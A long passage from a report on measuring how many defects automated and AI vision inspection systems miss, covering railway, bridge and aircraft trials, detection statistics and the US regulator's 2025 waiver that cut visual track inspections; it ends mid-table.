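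A field test run by the regulator avoids some of these problems because people and machines covered the same track within days of each other. In the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017), four government inspectors at each of two sites rode over the track in a truck and pressed a button when they saw a problem. A geometry system on a second truck made four runs at each site, and trained staff then removed apparent false alarms from its results. An independent consultant checked the track to establish which defects it actually had.

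Neither method was better overall at telling bad track from good. People were better at finding track that needed maintenance, such as track with raised spikes or moderately decayed ties, while the machine was better at finding safety-critical conditions that involved geometry. People also found ballast washing away beside a separated culvert pipe, which the machine missed. On average, inspectors missed 57% of the problem spots, and the machine and its editors missed 66%. Inspectors raised false alarms at about 8% of sound locations, compared with 0.7% for the machine and its editors.

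Both methods might do better in normal use. The inspectors were asked to stay in the truck, although they would usually get out to examine anything suspicious. The geometry system rode on a light vehicle, which presses the track down less than a loaded railcar does. Still, the high miss rates are a reason to doubt that a list of the defects a method can detect shows what it will find in practice.

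### Whether newer vision systems have closed the gaps

In December 2022, Congress asked the Federal Railroad Administration whether automated technology could detect every defect covered by the federal track rules. The agency's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) concluded that no combination of available technologies could, and that visual inspections were therefore still necessary.

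This answer also covered systems other than the lasers that measure track geometry. Railroads were already using ground-penetrating radar to examine ballast, laser scanning to map the land beside the track, cameras to photograph track parts, and systems that measure how far the track bends under load. Many used AI to interpret the results. The regulator said that nobody had yet proved these newer systems to be as accurate or reliable as the required visual inspections.

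Railroads were using vision systems heavily by 2026. Jefferies (2026), head of the railroads' association, told the Senate in *Statement for the Record of Ian Jefferies* that BNSF's camera system, THOR, had found 1,900 defects on 160,000 miles of track in 2025. THOR uses AI to find defects such as broken rails and broken joint bars, the plates that hold two lengths of rail together. Union Pacific's cameras, lasers and other sensors covered 644,000 miles that year. CPKC, a railroad in Canada, the US and Mexico, has built a detector that passes an electric current through the rails and stops trains if a break interrupts the current.

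Given these systems, the 74% figure is misleading as a description of what machines in general can do. It still describes the lasers, which the waiver relies on. Railroads may send the regulator data from vision systems but don't have to.

The 2023 conclusion very probably still holds, though for a shorter list of defects. Jefferies did not claim that the new systems together cover every regulated defect, and gave no detection rate for any of them. The 1,900 finds do not show how many broken rails THOR missed. Jefferies also said that most of the finds came long before a manual inspection would have caught them, but did not explain how BNSF determined this. The association's web page, *Automated Track Inspections*, still describes the future of track inspection as a combination of people and technology.

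Better AI will not help find broken fastenings that are hidden from view, or a tree that falls an hour after the camera passes. Detecting the tree would take more frequent checks or a permanent sensor.

### Why a count of defects does not measure accidents prevented

The number of defects a railroad finds is a poor measure of how well its inspections prevent derailments. The number rises if inspectors look harder or if the track gets worse, and it can fall because inspections are working. In testimony for BNSF in North Dakota, McBeth (2021) gave figures showing that as the railroad increased its automated testing there from 9,380 miles to 23,212, the defects found per 100 miles fell from 12.33 to 2.32. That implies the machines found about 1,160 defects in the first period and about 540 in the last, when they tested more than twice as many miles. Judged by the number of defects found, the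 program would seem to have become less useful while the track was improving.

Defects also differ greatly in how likely they are to derail a train. One broken rail may matter more than a hundred loose bolts. Cardwell testified that the lasers do not inspect for the defects behind most track-caused derailments. That would be a much stronger argument than the 74%, but the testimony gives no figures to support it. Geometry defects also cause substantial damage. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), a proposal to require regular laser measurement, put the reported damage from geometry-caused accidents at $191.6 million over ten years.

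Finding a defect doesn't always prevent an accident. Someone has to repair it or slow the trains in time, and another inspection might have caught it soon enough. National accident figures don't yet show how cutting inspections under the new waiver affects safety. Jefferies told the Senate that 2025 had the lowest rate of track-caused accidents on record, but no railroad had yet made those cuts.

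To decide whether to cancel a visual inspection, a manager can estimate from past records how many dangerous defects that visit would have found first. This means working out, for each type of defect, how long it would have remained before the next machine run or human visit caught it. A slightly wide gauge may be caught after a few days, while a failing culvert could go unnoticed until the track starts to sink.

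## Measuring how many rare defects are missed

Past inspection records can show which defects were first found during a visit, but they don't include defects that nobody found. To measure how many were missed, an organization has to compare its inspection results with a more complete account of the defects present. It can get one by building test pieces with known cracks or by reinspecting a real structure with a more sensitive method. The organization should test both the inspectors and the machine this way before it stops any visits, and it has to keep testing the machine afterward because its performance can change.

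### What inspectors find in controlled trials

In 2001 the Federal Highway Administration published trials in which 49 state inspectors examined seven bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. In routine inspections, they rated the condition of each main part of a bridge from 0 to 9, and as a group they gave each part an average of four or five different ratings. Two of the trials' ten tasks were in-depth inspections, which states often order to look for defects such as cracks. Inspectors correctly identified crack indications in only 3.9% of the weld inspections. The agency concluded that many in-depth inspections would reveal nothing more than a routine inspection could.

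In *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019), Campbell, Snyder and colleagues tested how well 30 working inspectors found cracks in steel. At Purdue University they built a frame resembling a two-span highway bridge, mounted steel specimens on it about 25 feet up, and had the inspectors examine them from a lift. The painted part of the course had 147 specimens and 70 cracks, from half an inch to 5⅜ inches long. On average the inspectors spent just over four hours on it and found 65% of the cracks. The best found 86% and the worst 31%. Each inspector also reported between 14 and 268 cracks that did not exist, and those who raised more false alarms did not find more real cracks.

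The first 11 inspectors also looked up at the frame from the ground, as they would in a routine inspection, and found 4% of the cracks. Some cracks were impossible to see from there. From the lift, they found only 11% of the cracks in unpainted weathering steel, partly because rust had grown over them. The researchers dropped both tests.

Part of the gap between 3.9% and 65% probably comes from the instructions. The Purdue inspectors knew they were looking for cracks, and there was about one crack for every two specimens. Cracks are far rarer on real bridges, and most of the participants had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers. People tend to miss more of what they seldom find, so the 65% is probably closer to a best case than to an average, although traffic keeps a real crack moving, which can stop rust from hiding it.

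The Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes a similar trial at Sandia National Laboratories. Twelve inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on a retired Boeing 737 and a set of test panels. The panels had 117 cracks long enough to see beside the rivets, and each inspector found between 22 and 77. Video recordings, usable for 11 of the 12 inspectors, showed that most errors came in searching. The inspectors stopped to look closely at only 44 to 69% of the cracked rivets, but when they did, most inspectors usually judged the rivets correctly. This supports giving at least some of the search to a machine.

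Skill at one task did not carry over reliably to another. On the aircraft itself, 24 of 98 small brackets had cracks, and inspectors found between 12 and 21 of them. The inspector with the worst score on the panels found 19, and did as well as anyone on the other flaws in the aircraft. The researchers thought the cracks in the panels probably did not look the way this inspector expected a crack to look. A test on artificial defects can give a misleading measure of a person's skill, and presumably of a neural network's too.

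Deciding what counts as a miss can also be hard. All 12 inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported a smaller crack about five inches above the break. At least one saw no point in looking further, because a mechanic would have to repair the whole frame anyway. The organizers should decide before a trial whether inspectors must report every defect or only enough to trigger the right repair.

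An organization can't use any of these figures as its own baseline, because the results varied so much with the task. To measure its own, it can have its usual inspectors check a stretch of real track or structure in their normal time, then use a more thorough method to find out which defects were present. Sandia used eddy-current testing, which finds cracks by the way they disturb an electric current in the metal. The stretch should include plenty of items without defects, so that the trial also measures false alarms. Several inspectors should take part, because individual results can differ as widely as 31% and 86%.

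### Detection curves

A detection rate of 65% lumps half-inch cracks together with five-inch ones. A detection curve instead shows the probability of finding a defect at each size. Researchers record the length of every crack and whether each inspector found it, then fit a curve to the hits and misses. The usual model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁a

where p is the probability of detection, a is the crack's length (or its logarithm), and b₀ and b₁ are the values that best fit the results. For the painted steel at Purdue, with lengths in millimeters, b₀ is −0.498 and b₁ is 0.0194, according to Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*. For a one-inch crack (25.4 mm) the right-hand side comes to almost exactly zero, so p is 50%. For a crack of 5½ inches it comes to about 2.2, and p is 90%. An engineer who counts on one close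 visual inspection to catch a two-inch crack has about a 62% chance of being right.

Engineers often quote the defect size at which detection reaches 90%, with a margin for the limited number of test defects. Campbell and colleagues could not calculate that margin because their inspectors' results were too scattered. Three of the 30 inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones. ENIQ, the European network on nuclear inspection, recommends at least 60 test defects for a detection curve based on hits and misses.

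Size is often only part of what makes a defect hard to find. At Sandia, inspectors found 0.13-inch cracks half the time on the test panels. On the aircraft, where cracks lay behind wiring and in awkward corners, the estimated length for the same detection rate was 4.5 inches, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 72 inches. Crack length predicted detection so poorly that a single curve for the whole aircraft was nearly useless. The researchers advised fitting a separate curve for each inspection task. The true length may be greater than 4.5 inches, because most of the cracks in that analysis were ones that at least one inspector had found.

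Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, reached a similar result with X-ray images of welds. They simulated 105 cracks and showed the images twice to each of five inspectors. Differences between cracks accounted for more of the variation than differences between inspectors. Tilting a tight crack by a few degrees can make it vanish from an X-ray. Better training does not help inspectors find such a crack, so the remedy is another exposure from a different angle.

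Comparing two curves also means accounting for false alarms, because lowering the threshold increases both the detection rate and the number of false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) therefore treats two methods as comparable only when their false alarm rates are the same.

### AI vision on real cracks

Kompanets and colleagues applied detection curves to a neural network, using photographs Dutch inspectors had taken on steel bridges. Some of the photographs are poorly lit or show dirt, oil stains or insects. The researchers trained the network on part of the collection, then tested it on 239 other photographs that showed cracks of known length. At the very low threshold they set, the network missed about 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in about 20% of the images.

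The table compares their curve at four crack lengths with the curve for the Purdue inspectors and one from an engineering guideline for visual inspection of offshore structures.

| Crack length | Purdue inspectors | Offshore guideline | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 50% | 41% | 71% |
| 2 inches | 62% | 57% | 81% |
| 5½ inches | 90% | 78% | 91% |
| 12 inches | Over 99% (beyond the lengths tested) | 88% | 95% |

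The network looks clearly better on short cracks, but the test favored it. The researchers knew a crack's length only if an inspector had found the crack and marked it on the steel, so the test contains no cracks that inspectors had overlooked. It also contains none that were out of the photographer's view. The marks may have helped the network, since some of the training pictures probably contained them too. The comparison also does not set the network and the inspectors to the same false alarm rate.

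For someone buying a camera system, the most useful result is that detection improves with image resolution. By the researchers' formula, the network's chance of finding a two-inch crack is about 33% at 0.5 pixels per millimeter, 61% at 1.5, 76% at 3 and 95% at 17. The network needed more than about 3 pixels per millimeter to beat the human detection curves, which with one typical drone camera meant flying within about 10 feet of the steel. A detection rate measured at that distance does not apply when wind keeps the drone 25 feet away.

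Software developers often report higher scores than these. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, cites a combination of three networks that reached 99% accuracy on railway defect images. Accuracy is the share of all images that the software labels correctly, so it is a poor measure of missed defects when defects are rare. If one image in 1,000 shows a defect, software that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but misses every defect.

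Benchmark images can also be easier than those taken during real inspections. *ResiliFlow* (2026), a paper on road inspection, warns that software may recognize a close-up crack but miss several small defects in a wide image, and that camera position, materials and weather can vary between cities. Scores also rise if photographs of the same bridge appear in both the training and test sets, because the network may have learned the scene. *Contour-Native Bridge Defect Detection and Compact Digital Archiving with Frequency-Supervised Fourier Contours* (2026) describes dividing images by bridge and inspection to limit this effect. In manufacturing, *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) reports large gaps between results on academic tests and on real production lines.

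No reliable figure exists for how far performance usually falls. Kompanets and colleagues found only a few case studies that compared crack-detection software with human inspection, and the results conflict. Wójcik and Żarski (2020) tried one program on concrete bridges and found that it was about 90% accurate but labeled most surface irregularities as cracks. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) found that a drone system detected cracks in bridge piers that an inspector had missed. In a trial by Kim, Ruan and colleagues (2025), an inspector found 90% of cracks with the software's help and 60% without it. Because a buyer cannot subtract a standard percentage from a vendor's score, the buyer has to test the system on its own track, aircraft or bridges.

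### How many test defects are enough

A full curve is not always necessary. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an engineering handbook on cracked structures, describes the alternative, which is to demonstrate a detection rate at one chosen size. A bridge owner might require the machine to find at least 90% of two-inch cracks, and test it only on cracks of that size.

Suppose a machine finds 90% of defects. Its chance of finding 29 out of 29 is 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times, or about 4.7%. A machine that finds fewer than 90% has an even smaller chance. So if a machine finds all 29, either it detects more than 90% of defects or it got a lucky result that had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians say that this result supports 90% detection with 95% confidence. Finding 28 out of 28 isn't quite enough to support that claim, because the chance would be 5.2%.

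Higher detection rates need much larger tests, as do tests that allow for a miss.

| Detection rate to support, with 95% confidence | Test defects needed with no misses | Test defects needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A machine that truly finds 98% of defects still has a 44% chance of failing the test by missing at least one of the 29. Organizers can reduce that risk by planning a larger test from the start that allows a miss or two. They should not let a vendor repeat the test until its machine passes, because a machine that finds only 90% of defects has about an even chance of passing at least once if it takes the 29-defect test on 14 separate sets.

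The arithmetic also assumes that each defect is a separate trial and that the test set resembles the defects in service. Twenty-nine photographs of the same crack count as roughly one trial. If all 29 cracks are clean and well lit, the result applies only to clean, well-lit cracks. A railroad wanting to show 90% detection for each of the ten defect types in the earlier list would need at least 290 test defects, and at least 2,990 to show 99%.

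Finding enough real defects can take a long time. If one fastening in 1,000 is broken, a crew would have to check about 299,000 by hand to find 299 broken ones. Making defective specimens is expensive, so Xia and colleagues used simulation. They say simulated images can greatly reduce the need for physical specimens, but only if researchers have validated the simulation for that use. For AI vision, simulated defects are probably best used to supplement a smaller set of real ones.

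### Why checking only flagged items hides misses

Many organizations will have a person confirm each item the machine flags. This measures how many flags are false, but it cannot measure the detection rate, since every missed defect is among the unflagged items.

The best-case machine in the earlier example flagged 2,096 items out of 100,000, of which 98 were real defects. Suppose its detection rate falls from 98% to 49%, with no change in false alarms. The reviewers will confirm 49 defects instead of 98. That drop could mean the software has stopped working properly, but good maintenance would produce the same drop, as it may have done on BNSF's track in North Dakota. Someone has to look at items the machine passed to tell the two explanations apart.

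### Estimating the total from two inspections

One way to measure how many rare defects are missed is to have people inspect the same items without seeing the machine's results, then compare the two lists. Suppose the machine finds 60 real defects, people find 50, and 40 appear on both lists. Together they have found 70 different defects.

The overlap gives an estimate of how many defects both the machine and the people missed. People found 40 of the machine's 60 defects, or two-thirds. If they also found two-thirds of all the defects, their 50 finds imply a total of 75. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives the same total: 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75. By this estimate, both inspections missed five defects, the machine found 80% (60 of 75), and people found 67% (50 of 75).

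This works only if a defect that one inspection misses is no harder than average for the other to find, and often it is harder. Suppose another 25 cracks lie under thick grime, where neither the camera nor the inspector can detect them. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 75. But the true total would be 100, the machine's detection rate would be 60%, and both inspections would have missed 30 cracks instead of five.

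The Purdue trial shows that such shared blind spots exist. All 30 inspectors missed the same three of the 70 cracks, one of which was 3¼ inches long. If each inspector had an independent 65% chance of finding each crack, the chance of all 30 missing a particular crack would be about two in 100 trillion. Some long cracks were in places where people did not see them, yet 23 of the 30 inspectors found the shortest crack on the course.

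The estimated total can also be too large when the two inspections detect different types of defect, as track lasers and people largely do, because the overlap is then small. With an overlap of 10 in the example, the formula would give 300 defects. An organization should therefore make a separate estimate for each type of defect that both inspections can detect.

The estimate of total defects is unstable when the counts are small. If the machine finds six defects, people find five, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 7.5. With five matches it would be six, and with three it would be 10. Even if the machine finds 60, people find 50, and 40 match, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 70 to 81. Someone also has to confirm that each find is real, because a false alarm that appears on only one list inflates the total.

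When both inspections rely on what is visible, it is therefore safer to treat the estimate of five as a minimum. Looking for the remaining defects requires a different kind of test on part of the structure. At Audenshaw, neither the cameras nor the supervisor's inspection revealed the broken screws, and later checks by hand found loose or broken screws at 12 of 198 similar sites.

### Sampling what the machine has passed

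Once an organization has cut its visits, it has fewer human inspections to compare with the machine's. It can still have people examine a random sample of unflagged images, but misses may be so rare that the sample is unlikely to contain any.

Suppose one unflagged image in 10,000 hides a defect. A random sample of 1,000 images has only about a 10% chance of containing one. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 images. Mainblades quotes 20 to 30 seconds per photograph for aircraft, and at that rate one person would need about 170 to 250 hours to read them. This assumes the reader spots any defect in the sample. If the reader finds only 65% of defects, as the Purdue inspectors did, a 95% chance of finding one requires about 46,000 images.

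Finding no missed defects in a sample of 1,000 images is weak evidence that the machine rarely misses them. With 95% confidence, it rules out only a miss rate above about three in 1,000 images. If the machine has passed a million images, as many as 3,000 could still hide a defect. For other clean samples, dividing three by the number of images gives roughly the highest miss rate that remains plausible.

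Where photographs overlap, the sample should consist of physical locations instead of individual photographs. Otherwise the reader may examine the same sound rivet five times and count it as five separate checks. Someone should also visit a few of the locations, because a defect that the camera did not capture cannot be found in the photographs.

### Targeted samples and seeded defects

An organization can find more missed defects in the same hours by reviewing images that are more likely to contain them. These include images that scored just below the threshold, dark or blurred images, and images of places with a history of repairs. Suppose the million unflagged images contain 100 defects, and 80 of these are among 40,000 images that scored just below the threshold. That is one defect per 500 images, so a random sample of 1,000 from this group has an 86% chance of containing at least one.

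The other 20 defects are among the remaining 960,000 images, where a sample of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of containing any. These misses may be more worrying, because the network gave them low scores, perhaps for lack of similar defects in its training pictures, so part of the sample should remain random. The results from the two groups also have to be kept separate, since pooling them would overcount defects from the most likely places and greatly exaggerate the overall miss rate.

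A seeded defect is one that someone places deliberately to see whether the inspection finds it. It can be physical, such as a missing rail clip on a siding closed to traffic, or digital, such as an old photograph of a confirmed crack added to the day's images. A physical defect tests the camera, the lighting, the software and the person who reads the result. A digital one does not test the camera, but it is cheaper and puts nobody at risk.

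Seeding known defects can reveal a drop in performance much faster than random sampling. Suppose 100,000 items contain 100 real defects, and the machine's detection rate falls from 95% to 70%, so that it misses 30 defects instead of five. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged items would contain an average of 0.05 missed defects before the drop and 0.3 after it, so the person checking the sample would probably find none either time. With 29 seeded defects, the machine would miss an average of about 1.5 before the drop and almost nine after it.

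But seeding measures only how well an inspection finds the planted defects. The Purdue researchers cut their rivet-hole cracks with an electrically charged wire and grew the other two kinds by loading the steel repeatedly. Inspectors were about 16 percentage points less likely to find the grown cracks than rivet-hole cracks of the same length. The cracks were also in different places, which may explain the difference, but artificial cracks could well be easier to spot. They can also become harder to spot over time, as the cracks in the weathering steel did when they rusted over. Seeding also can't measure how often inspections miss types of defect that nobody has thought of.

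| Method | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Double inspection | Compares people and machine on the same real defects | Cannot count defects that both find hard |
| Random sample of unflagged items | Estimates the overall miss rate and can turn up unexpected defects | Needs tens of thousands of items when misses are rare |
| Targeted sample of unflagged items | Finds real misses with less work | Cannot give the overall rate alone, and overlooks misses with low scores |
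| Seeded defects | Quickly shows a fall in performance | Covers only known defects, which may be easier than real ones |

If the budget allows only a little checking, seeding should probably come first, because a monthly set of a few dozen seeds can show whether the system still works. Targeted sampling is better for finding new kinds of error to correct. Neither method can show that the machine misses only one defect in 10,000 images.

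The organization has to record every seed's location and removal date, so that no physical seed stays in service and no crew goes out to repair a digital one. Reviewers should not know which images contain seeds. The organization should also count the software's misses separately from the reviewers' misses.

### Signs of a silent failure

Simple counts can reveal some failures before anyone finds a missed defect. The most basic check compares what the machine recorded with what it was supposed to record, yard by yard or panel by panel. This check would have exposed the unmeasured crossover at Eastleigh. The system should report any gap as "not inspected", never as "no defects found".

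Dirty or misaligned cameras may still deliver a full set of images. A smeared lens blurs fine detail much as a lower resolution does, so it is likely to reduce the detection rate too. Software can measure each image's sharpness and brightness and reject those below a set limit. Photographing a fixed target beside the track or on the hangar wall during every run provides a further check.

The total number of flags is another useful warning sign. When defects are rare, most flags are false alarms, and a dirty lens would probably hide many of the stains and shadows that cause them. The total would then drop sharply, and someone should check the camera before treating the drop as an improvement. The total is less useful if the software has stopped recognizing just one rare type of defect, because it would barely change. In the example of 100,000 items, even losing half the real defects would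 lower it only from 2,096 to 2,047, which nobody would notice. Seeds of the missed type are more likely to reveal the problem.

A software update can make the machine worse at finding some defects while increasing the total it finds. Suppose the old version finds 285 of 299 test defects and the new one finds 290. The new version may have found 13 that the old one missed and missed eight that the old one found. If all eight are cracks at the same kind of weld, the update has made the machine worse at finding those cracks, even though the total rose. The organization should run both versions on the same images and look at every defect that only the old one found. It should withhold those images from the vendor, since a network trained on them could pass the test without getting better at finding other defects. An update may also change what the scores mean, so the old threshold may no longer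 be right.

Even if the software stays the same, a new paint color, a different rail clip design or the first snow of winter can produce images unlike those in the original test. Each change requires a new set of test defects under the new conditions, and people need to keep inspecting those places until the machine passes.

When one of these checks fails, every clean result since the last successful check is in doubt. That means about a week of inspections with weekly seeds, but it could mean a year of them with a yearly test. If the stored images are good, a corrected version of the software can search them again, but if the lens was dirty, somebody has to go back and inspect the structure.

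## Cutting human track inspections: the US waiver of 2025

On December 5, 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) allowed railroads to cut visual track inspections from two a week to one if they measure the geometry of their track at least once a month. This is the clearest case so far of a regulator accepting automated inspections in place of human ones, and it followed seven years of tests and lawsuits.

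The waiver relies on track geometry measurement, and data from AI vision systems is optional. The results will therefore be better evidence of what happens when people inspect track less often than of how well AI interprets images.

### From the first tests to the industry's request

Federal rules require two visual inspections a week, at least a day apart, on most busy main lines. Railroads need permission to send people less often, but they can run lasers over the same track as often as they like, as the transportation unions' federation, TTD, points out in *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025).

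FRA first gave that permission in September 2018, for BNSF's test in Nebraska and Wyoming. *Trains* magazine reports that visual inspections there fell to as few as two a month on some track, which left inspectors more time for trouble spots such as switches. FRA then approved tests by five other large railroads. According to FRA's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs*, a 2021 report to Congress, each test ran in phases. The railroad measured its track more often, sent inspectors less often, and moved to the next phase only if it met specified safety targets. FRA inspectors examined the track at the start, and the agency compared the railroads' results with those from its own geometry cars.

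The lasers measure the distance between the rails to within 0.04 inches, while an inspector on foot with good hand tools is more likely to be within an eighth of an inch. By late 2021, no geometry defect had caused a derailment on the test track.

The tests showed much less about the effect of sending fewer people to inspect the track. FRA (2025) acknowledged in the letter granting the waiver that several of the railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum.

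BNSF finished its test first, and in January 2021 FRA gave it a waiver extending the arrangement to its main route between Chicago and Los Angeles. BNSF soon asked to add another 4,717 miles, including its route to Seattle. FRA refused in March 2022 and turned down a similar request from Norfolk Southern the same year. It wanted to wait for its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee, which includes railroads, unions and suppliers, to recommend an industry-wide rule.

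The committee's working group met 11 times. In October 2023, FRA told the group that the tests had shown "potential safety benefits" from the lasers, but that a fuller assessment would require more data. The group decided it could not reach a consensus, and the committee closed the task in March 2024 without making a recommendation. Three months later, a federal appeals court rejected all of FRA's reasons for refusing to let BNSF expand its program and ordered the agency to allow the expansion.

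In October 2024, FRA proposed requiring railroads to run geometry measurements a few times a year. But in April 2025, the railroads' association asked FRA, in the petition by Gordon, to let its members cut visual inspections by more than three-quarters, to two a month.

Earlier waivers had already allowed three commuter railroads to make fewer visual inspections. These waivers, the oldest from the 1970s, allowed one inspection a week if a geometry car ran every three months. Only the Long Island Rail Road's waiver is still in force. FRA handles such waivers separately because commuter railroads have very different equipment and operations, and their geometry cars carry a crew.

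### What the railroads asked for and what they got

FRA granted only part of the request. The table compares what was requested with what FRA granted. Severe defects in the table are "multiclass" defects, which force trains to slow by at least two speed classes.

| | Industry's request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Geometry measurement | At least monthly | At least monthly |
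| Limit on geometry defects | 4.0 per 100 miles tested | 2.0 per 100 miles tested |
| Limit on severe defects | 0.2 per 100 miles tested | 0.1 per 100 miles tested |
| Return to full visual inspection | After two months in a row over a limit | The week after exceeding a limit |
| Time to act on a defect the machine finds | 72 hours, or 48 if severe | 24 hours, or at once if severe |

Gordon chose 4.0 partly because it would let railroads use the waiver on much of their track. That figure was below the industry's average of 5.91 before the tests. FRA instead used the stricter limits from BNSF's 2021 waiver. Gordon also wanted the second month as a grace period, because repairs made late in one month might not show up in that month's measurements. FRA decided that the delay left too much risk of a derailment.

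The number of visual inspections was the most common concern in the 34 public comments. FRA chose one inspection a week because that was the most common frequency in the tests, and said that railroads should demonstrate that frequency widely before anyone considers a lower one. The agency will decide after the first year whether a further cut is appropriate, so the quality of that year's data matters.

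### How the waiver works

A railroad gives FRA at least 30 days' notice. It lists the subdivisions (named stretches of line) it wants to include, says how it will group them, and submits the previous month's inspection records. It also has to train the inspectors and supervisors who work on them. Once the waiver starts, the railroad cannot change the list or the groups for a year, so it cannot drop a subdivision that is doing badly.

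The machine then measures every main track and siding at least once a month. A qualified person reviews the data and removes false readings. Anything the reviewer doesn't reject counts as a defect. After the review, the railroad must protect trains from a severe defect immediately and from any other geometry defect within 24 hours, for example by repairing the track or imposing a slow order. Someone must also measure each defect on site.

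By the Saturday after each run, the railroad calculates its two defect rates. If a group is over either limit, then starting on Sunday every subdivision in the group goes back to two visual inspections per week until both rates are within the limits again.

The railroad must send FRA a monthly report that lists every inspection and defect, any track that a person or machine should have inspected but didn't, and every derailment, with an analysis of the cause if the track caused it. It must also tell FRA within 24 hours about any derailment on waiver track, even one that did too little damage to fall under the normal reporting rules. FRA says it will publish the monthly reports with its own analysis.

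Track that the machine misses is a weak point. Under Gordon's petition, any missed stretch would have gone back to full visual inspection the following week. The waiver's conditions require a report on the gaps and what the railroad did about the risk, but don't spell out an automatic return to visual inspection. BMWED says FRA has had to monitor the railroads to make sure they don't cut visual inspections where the machines haven't run often enough.

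A bigger weakness is that both limits count only geometry defects. A railroad could keep inspecting a line once a week while its ties rotted and its drains blocked, as long as the line stayed within 2.0 and 0.1. BNSF's 2021 waiver included a measure of the defects that people found. The 2025 waiver requires railroads to report those defects but sets no limit on them. FRA can still pause the waiver for a railroad if, for example, bad track causes derailments or FRA inspectors find much worse conditions than the railroad reports, but someone at FRA has to notice the problem and decide to act.

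### How grouping can hide a bad stretch

Suppose a railroad puts four subdivisions in one group and measures each of them once a month. The numbers below are invented.

| Subdivision | Miles tested each month | Defects in May | Defects in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| Whole group | 1,000 | 17 | 21 |
| Defects per 100 miles tested | | 1.7 | 2.1 |

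In May, subdivision A has eight defects per 100 miles, four times the limit. But the group as a whole is at 1.7, so inspectors still visit A only once a week. In June, A gets worse and the group reaches 2.1, so all four subdivisions go back to two inspections a week, although there is nothing wrong with the other three. If A had been a group of its own, it would have had full inspections since May and the others would have kept their reduced schedule.

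The limits apply to miles tested, so extra runs over good track also lower the rate. If the railroad repaired the defects on B, C and D in June and then measured those three again without finding any more, it would have 21 defects in 1,900 miles, or 1.1 per 100. The group would be well within the limit, even though A's condition hadn't changed. FRA forbids railroads to impose a slow order just before a run and lift it afterward without doing any work, but the conditions don't mention extra runs, which are usually a good thing. Calculating the rate for each subdivision as well as for the group would expose the problem.

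Group size matters even more for severe defects. The limit is 0.1 per 100 miles tested, so a railroad must test 1,000 miles of a group's track in a month before the group can have one severe defect without exceeding it. Union Pacific divided about 2,198 miles of track into 10 groups, averaging 220 miles each, so it would have to test a typical group five times a month for one severe defect to be allowed. CSX put all 40 of its subdivisions, with 4,516 miles of track, into one group.

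According to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), CSX's machines tested 26,730 miles in April 2026, before its waiver began. At that rate of testing, the group could have 26 severe defects and 534 geometry defects in a month without exceeding either limit. The machines found one severe defect and 60 geometry defects, so CSX seems to be well below both limits. Still, BMWED is right that large groups can mask local problems. A railroad with small groups will also exceed the limits more often than one with large groups, even if their track is equally good.

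### What the pilot figures can show

The railroads' main evidence that the trade is safe comes from the test programs. MxV Rail, the research arm of the railroads' association, analyzed results from six railroads. Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* (2025), a comment to FRA from a free-market think tank, reports that geometry defects fell 92%, from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles tested, and that track-caused derailments on main lines fell from 11 a year to three. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that Norfolk Southern's defect rate fell nearly fivefold.

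The defect rate can fall this much without the track getting any better. Suppose 100 miles of track develop 12 geometry defects a year, and the railroad repairs each one as soon as a machine finds it. With four runs a year, the machine tests 400 miles and finds 12 defects, or 3.0 per 100 miles tested. With 50 runs, it tests 5,000 miles and finds the same 12 defects, or 0.24 per 100 miles tested.

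More frequent laser runs make this track safer because each defect goes unnoticed for about four days on average instead of about 46. But the railroad would get that benefit whether it did two visual inspections a week or one.

In the real tests, some of the improvement probably also came from better maintenance, because repeated measurement shows a railroad where its track keeps going out of shape. Measurement, maintenance and visual inspection all changed during the same period, so the 92% cannot be credited to any one of them. The test track was also not typical, since its rate of 3.08 before the tests was about half the industry average of 5.91.

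The fall in derailments from 11 to three is harder to dismiss. If each figure covers one year and the underlying risk did not change, the chance that three or fewer of the 14 derailments would fall in the second year is only about 3%. But track-caused derailments were already declining nationwide, from 695 in 2011 to 382 in 2020.

None of the three remaining derailments involved the kind of defect that the lasers look for. Two happened while people were still inspecting the track twice a week, and one while the test was inactive. So on these figures, no track-caused derailment happened on a main line while a railroad was running the machines and sending people to inspect less often. This gives the railroads' case some support, but it doesn't rule out a moderate increase in risk, because a count of zero is statistically consistent with an expected number as high as three, and some railroads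 never reduced their inspections at all.

Inspectors reported 10,645 defects unrelated to track geometry before the tests and 14,831 in 2021, during the tests, an increase of 39%. Between 60% and 80% of these were at switches and other special trackwork that the lasers cannot inspect. The Reason Foundation takes this as a sign that people and machines complement each other, and inspectors with fewer routine miles to cover may have looked at switches more carefully. But the switches might also have been getting worse, and the totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The 2025 waiver doesn't require a railroad to use the hours it saves to inspect switches.

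### The first months under the waiver

The table shows where the first three railroads planned to use the waiver, as BMWED summarizes their notices to FRA.

| Railroad | Start in 2026 | Track miles | Reporting groups |
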